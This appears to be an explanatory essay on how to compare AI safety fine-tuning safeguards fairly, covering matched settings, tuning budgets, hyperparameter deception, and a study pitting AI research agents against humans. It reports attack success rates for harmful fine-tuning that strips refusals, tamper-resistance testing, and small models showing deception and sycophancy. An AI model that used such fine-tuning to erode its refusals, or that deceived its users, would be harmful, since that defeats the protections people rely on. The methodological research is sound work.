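| Settings | What happens if a developer adds the treatment and changes nothing else? |
| Number of tuning trials | Which method does better after a given number of attempts to tune it? |
| Compute | Which method gives the better result for a given amount of computing? |
| Task performance | Among models that do the job equally well, which is safer? |
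| Distance from the starting model | Does the treatment do anything besides limit how far the model moves? |

It can be impossible to match every setting. Replay adds examples, so an arm with replay and an arm without it can't have the same number of both epochs and updates. Even when every setting can match, a shared learning rate may work for AsFT but fall outside the range where BEA works. The comparison would then mostly measure the effect of the chosen rate.

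Comparing methods with equal numbers of trials is misleading when their search ranges are not equally good. Dodge and colleagues point out that researchers already know roughly which settings suit a popular method, so each trial on it is more useful than a trial on an unfamiliar one. Trials can also differ greatly in the computation they require. In their comparison of text classifiers, an average run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor.

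Giving both arms equal compute can make a safeguard look more effective than it is if the safeguard increases the compute needed for each training step. If it doubles the compute per step, the treated model gets half as many steps as the baseline and may keep its refusals just because it trained less.

Equal task performance prevents that mistake, but the task score may not reflect damage elsewhere. In the replay study, Mistral's average programming score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four main arms, yet those arms refused between 3.9% and 66.4% of the harmless requests. A developer who looked only at the programming score and ASR would choose the arm with an ASR of 1.0%, even though it refused many harmless requests.

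Equal distance is the most easily misused standard, because it hides a real effect if the treatment works by reducing distance. Suppose a model's ASR, in percent, is 4 + 10d, where d is its KL distance from the starting model. The baseline ends at d = 1.6 with an ASR of 20%. A safeguard halves the distance, which lowers ASR to 12%. A comparison at equal distance shows no effect, even though a developer who uses the safeguard gets a model with an ASR 8 points lower. Statisticians call distance a mediator here, because the treatment's effect passes through it. The comparison is still useful for checking whether a simpler change, such as stopping training earlier, would work as well.

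AsFT may be a real case of this. Yang and colleagues found that the updates from harmful training data were almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. If the alignment direction is a single direction in weight space, nearly all of such an update lies outside it. A penalty on the orthogonal part would then restrict almost the whole update, much as a general penalty on distance would. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead didn't make the model safer, but that penalty would have restricted very little. A control arm with an equally strong penalty on movement in every direction would test whether the alignment direction matters.

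Models at similar distances can also behave very differently. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far training had turned the direction in Mistral's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. The direction turned by similar amounts in the plain arm (cosine similarity to the original of 0.737) and the arm that learned from safe answers (0.718), but their attack success rates were 69.6% and 1.0%. They measured one internal direction, not KL distance, but the result is a good reason to plot safety against distance for each arm rather than treat distance as a substitute for safety.

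### Reporting results against the tuning budget

Since no single budget is right for everyone, Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best result for every budget up to the one the researchers used. This needs no extra training if they tuned by random search, in which each trial uses randomly drawn settings. From N completed trials, the expected best score after n trials is

Σ v [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

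where the sum covers the distinct scores v, and P is the share of the N trials for which the condition holds. The bracket is the probability that v is the best of n scores.

For attack success rates, where lower is better, the inequality signs reverse. Suppose five trials of a safeguard gave rates of 6%, 8%, 10%, 14% and 22%. The expected best rate is 12.0% after one trial, 9.0% after two and 7.8% after three. A paper that reported only the 6% would compare the safeguard's luckiest trial with whatever rate the baseline got.

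Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to understate how good the best result will be. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes part of the budget. Averaging the better result over all ten distinct pairs in the example gives 8.2% instead of 9.0%. Tang and colleagues also found that the usual method for computing confidence intervals around the estimate works poorly. Neither problem invalidates the idea of a budget curve, but a curve based on a handful of trials is very rough.

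The curves can also show that a baseline was undertuned. Dodge and colleagues re-examined a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that matching the published results would take about 20 random trials for the new model and only 2 for the simplest baseline. With more trials, all the models scored substantially higher than published, and which model scored highest depended on the number of trials.

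A comparison can be valid even if the tuning budgets are unequal. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials wouldn't change the conclusion, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. A team can therefore make a convincing case with less compute by tuning the baseline more than its own method, as Chaudhry did in the comparison of GRPO and RFT.

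Conference checklists encourage researchers to disclose these details. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, made a reproducibility checklist compulsory for submissions in 2019. Dodge and colleagues built on it with a list that includes the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the best settings, and the method and criterion for choosing them. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, 10% gave the number of trials, 8% gave the search ranges, and none reported everything on the list.

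A completed checklist doesn't make a comparison fair. A paper could truthfully report 50 trials for its safeguard and one for its baseline and satisfy every item. But readers would at least be able to see the mismatch.

### Conclusions that depend on the search range

Two teams can use the same number of trials and still reach opposite conclusions because they searched different ranges. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this hyperparameter deception. They reproduced a well-known result in which SGD, a plain form of gradient descent, trained an image classifier better than Adam. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula that most people leave alone, Adam matched SGD. The confidence intervals in the first experiment did not reflect the effect of the search range, because they covered only the variation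 between runs with the chosen settings.

To define the problem exactly, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who chooses the search ranges and random seeds and may hide some of the results. A procedure is safe from deception within a time budget t if

¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p)

Here p is a claim such as "SGD is better than Adam", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". B p means that the researchers conclude p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon can bring something about within an expected time of t. So the demon must not be able to get the researchers to conclude p from one search and the opposite from another.

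They prove that a cautious form of random search meets this condition. The researchers run K × R trials, split them into R groups of K, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. The number of groups must be at least

R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ from one another. The proof guarantees consistent conclusions but not correct ones, since all the permitted searches could miss the best settings.

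The number of trials required depends heavily on γ. If t is 100 trials and each group has 10, then γ = 0.1 requires 6 groups, or 60 trials, but γ = 1 requires 470 groups, or 4,700 trials. So the guarantee is practical only when researchers already agree closely on where to search.

In their own test, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version with 200 trials per optimizer. They repeatedly drew 11 trials and took the majority verdict, and about 79% of these verdicts were that SGD was not better than Adam. They could therefore conclude that SGD was not better if they required 75% agreement, but could conclude nothing if they required 80%.

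*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) borrows a more exploratory approach from psychology called multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices the researchers could have made. The paper that introduced the method re-examined a claim that women's menstrual cycles and relationship status affect their politics, and found that the result depended heavily on the definition of "single". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) had already proposed applying the method to hyperparameters.

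The number of combinations grows quickly. One reanalysis in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a study of computational social science, has 960. Training a model for every combination is usually impractical, so Bell and colleagues train at a sample of points and fit a statistical model that predicts the results in between. The program then selects the new points that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This method maps the whole range of settings instead of concentrating on the best ones, as ordinary tuning does.

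They applied it to the same dispute about SGD and Adam, giving both optimizers the same learning rate at each point. SGD did better over a wide range of rates, but Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between them, and ε accounted for almost none.

This seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues, who found that the result depended on ε. The difference probably comes from the ranges they searched. Bell and colleagues tried values of ε up to 0.0001, while the final search by Cooper and colleagues used values from 10 billion to 1 trillion. With ε that large, Adam stops adjusting the step for each weight and behaves much like SGD with momentum. That is partly why Adam caught up, and whether it counts as a fair result depends on what people mean by "Adam". A multiverse analysis can't settle this, because someone still has to decide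 which choices are reasonable.

Another experiment by Bell and colleagues shows why varying one setting at a time isn't enough. Over 224 training runs, accuracy on new images had almost no correlation with learning rate (0.08) and only a weak one with batch size (−0.2). Looking at both settings together, they found that accuracy on the two simpler image datasets stayed high as long as batch size and learning rate rose in step. The formal evidence for an interaction is weak, since their test favours it by less than two to one, but the same pattern appeared in all three model designs.

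### Automated researchers against human ones

Budgets are hard to match when the arms are researchers, as a recent comparison of AI agents with people shows. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that invent training methods to fix problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the same problems. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

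| Per problem | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Five agents for up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours per idea |
| Methods tried | 44 to 221 | 1 to 7 |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt, plus the other agents' results and code | None |
| Cost of labour | About $4 per agent per hour | $150 per hour |

The budgets were not comparable, but which side had more depends on the measure. The humans had the advantage in labour cost, since running all five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, less than the $1,200 for one eight-hour human idea. But they had far fewer trials and far less feedback and compute. At half an hour of training per method, 150 agent methods take 75 GPU hours, while six human ideas with three seeds each take about 9 hours.

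The number of trials alone could explain why the agents won on all seven problems. Suppose the scores of the agents' methods and the human ideas were all independent draws from the same distribution. For deception, the agents tried 163 methods and the humans 6, so the best of the 169 would be an agent's 96% of the time. With the actual number of methods tried on each problem, the agents would win all seven about 77% of the time.

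Chen and colleagues also report that the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This does little to answer the objection, because overtaking the humans within hours is weak evidence that the agents' ideas were better. If the ideas were equally good, the agents would have an even chance of beating the best of seven human ideas within their first seven attempts. On jailbreaks, where there were seven human ideas, they needed 14.5 hours, or about 45 attempts if they worked at a steady pace. This calculation can't show that the agents' ideas were worse, because their attempts built on one another.

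Feedback was just as unequal, because an agent whose method failed could try again, while the human researchers could not fix theirs. A method scored zero if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150, and that they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Their main finding, that the agents' methods reduce the problems, is better supported. The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Luck on the original benchmarks therefore can't fully explain the finding, but this test didn't compare agents with humans.

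In a better-matched experiment from the same study, the team started 30 agent runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction, with the same problems and resources. The two sets performed about equally well. Smaller experiments removed one part of the agents' system at a time. These compared the same number of attempts but had only one run per version. Chen and colleagues call those results suggestive, because repeating a version changed the score by more than the versions differed from each other.

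The team could test the ideas more fairly by training 30 methods that agents propose before seeing any scores, with three seeds per method and the same number of methods per problem as the humans. At half an hour per run, this would take only 45 hours on one processor. To compare whole researchers, and not just their first ideas, the team would need to give the humans the same scores and repeated attempts as the agents.

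### When a full sweep costs too much

The most common objection to these standards is that they require too much compute for large models. Testing five learning rates in two arms with three seeds each takes 30 runs. Each of Chandna and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs with long texts took about three days on eight processors, so 30 of them, run one after another on the same machines, would take about 90 days.

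The objection is sound for runs of that size, but many safety experiments are much smaller. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a single processor, and Chen and colleagues had enough compute for well over a hundred half-hour runs on most of the problems they studied. A team that can try 150 versions of a treatment also has enough compute to tune its baseline.

When runs are expensive, the team should vary the learning rate first, since it so often decides the result. The smallest defensible comparison uses four trained models, with each arm trained at the same two learning rates. If the original arms used different rates, this takes only two extra runs, one for each missing combination. If they used the same rate, the two extra runs should use a clearly different one that still lets the model learn its task. The team should choose the rates and the measure of success before seeing any results,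 and report task performance alongside safety for all four models.

In the invented example, this minimum would take 2 new runs instead of 16. The gap would be 9 points at the high rate and 3 at the low one. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the standard error for a gap between single runs is about 2.8. The team could say with some confidence that the safeguard helps at the high rate, but couldn't tell whether it helps at the low one. Repeating a run on a smaller model would give a rough idea of the variation between seeds, though the variation may be different for a large model.

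A team that lacks the resources for even two more runs can do the four-cell test on a smaller model from the same family. Its claim should then cover only that model, because the best learning rate and the size of the effect can both change with scale.

Four models are not enough to show that a safeguard withstands deliberate attack. TamperBench used 40 trials per attack to test this. A team that can run only a few attacks should list them and claim resistance only to those.
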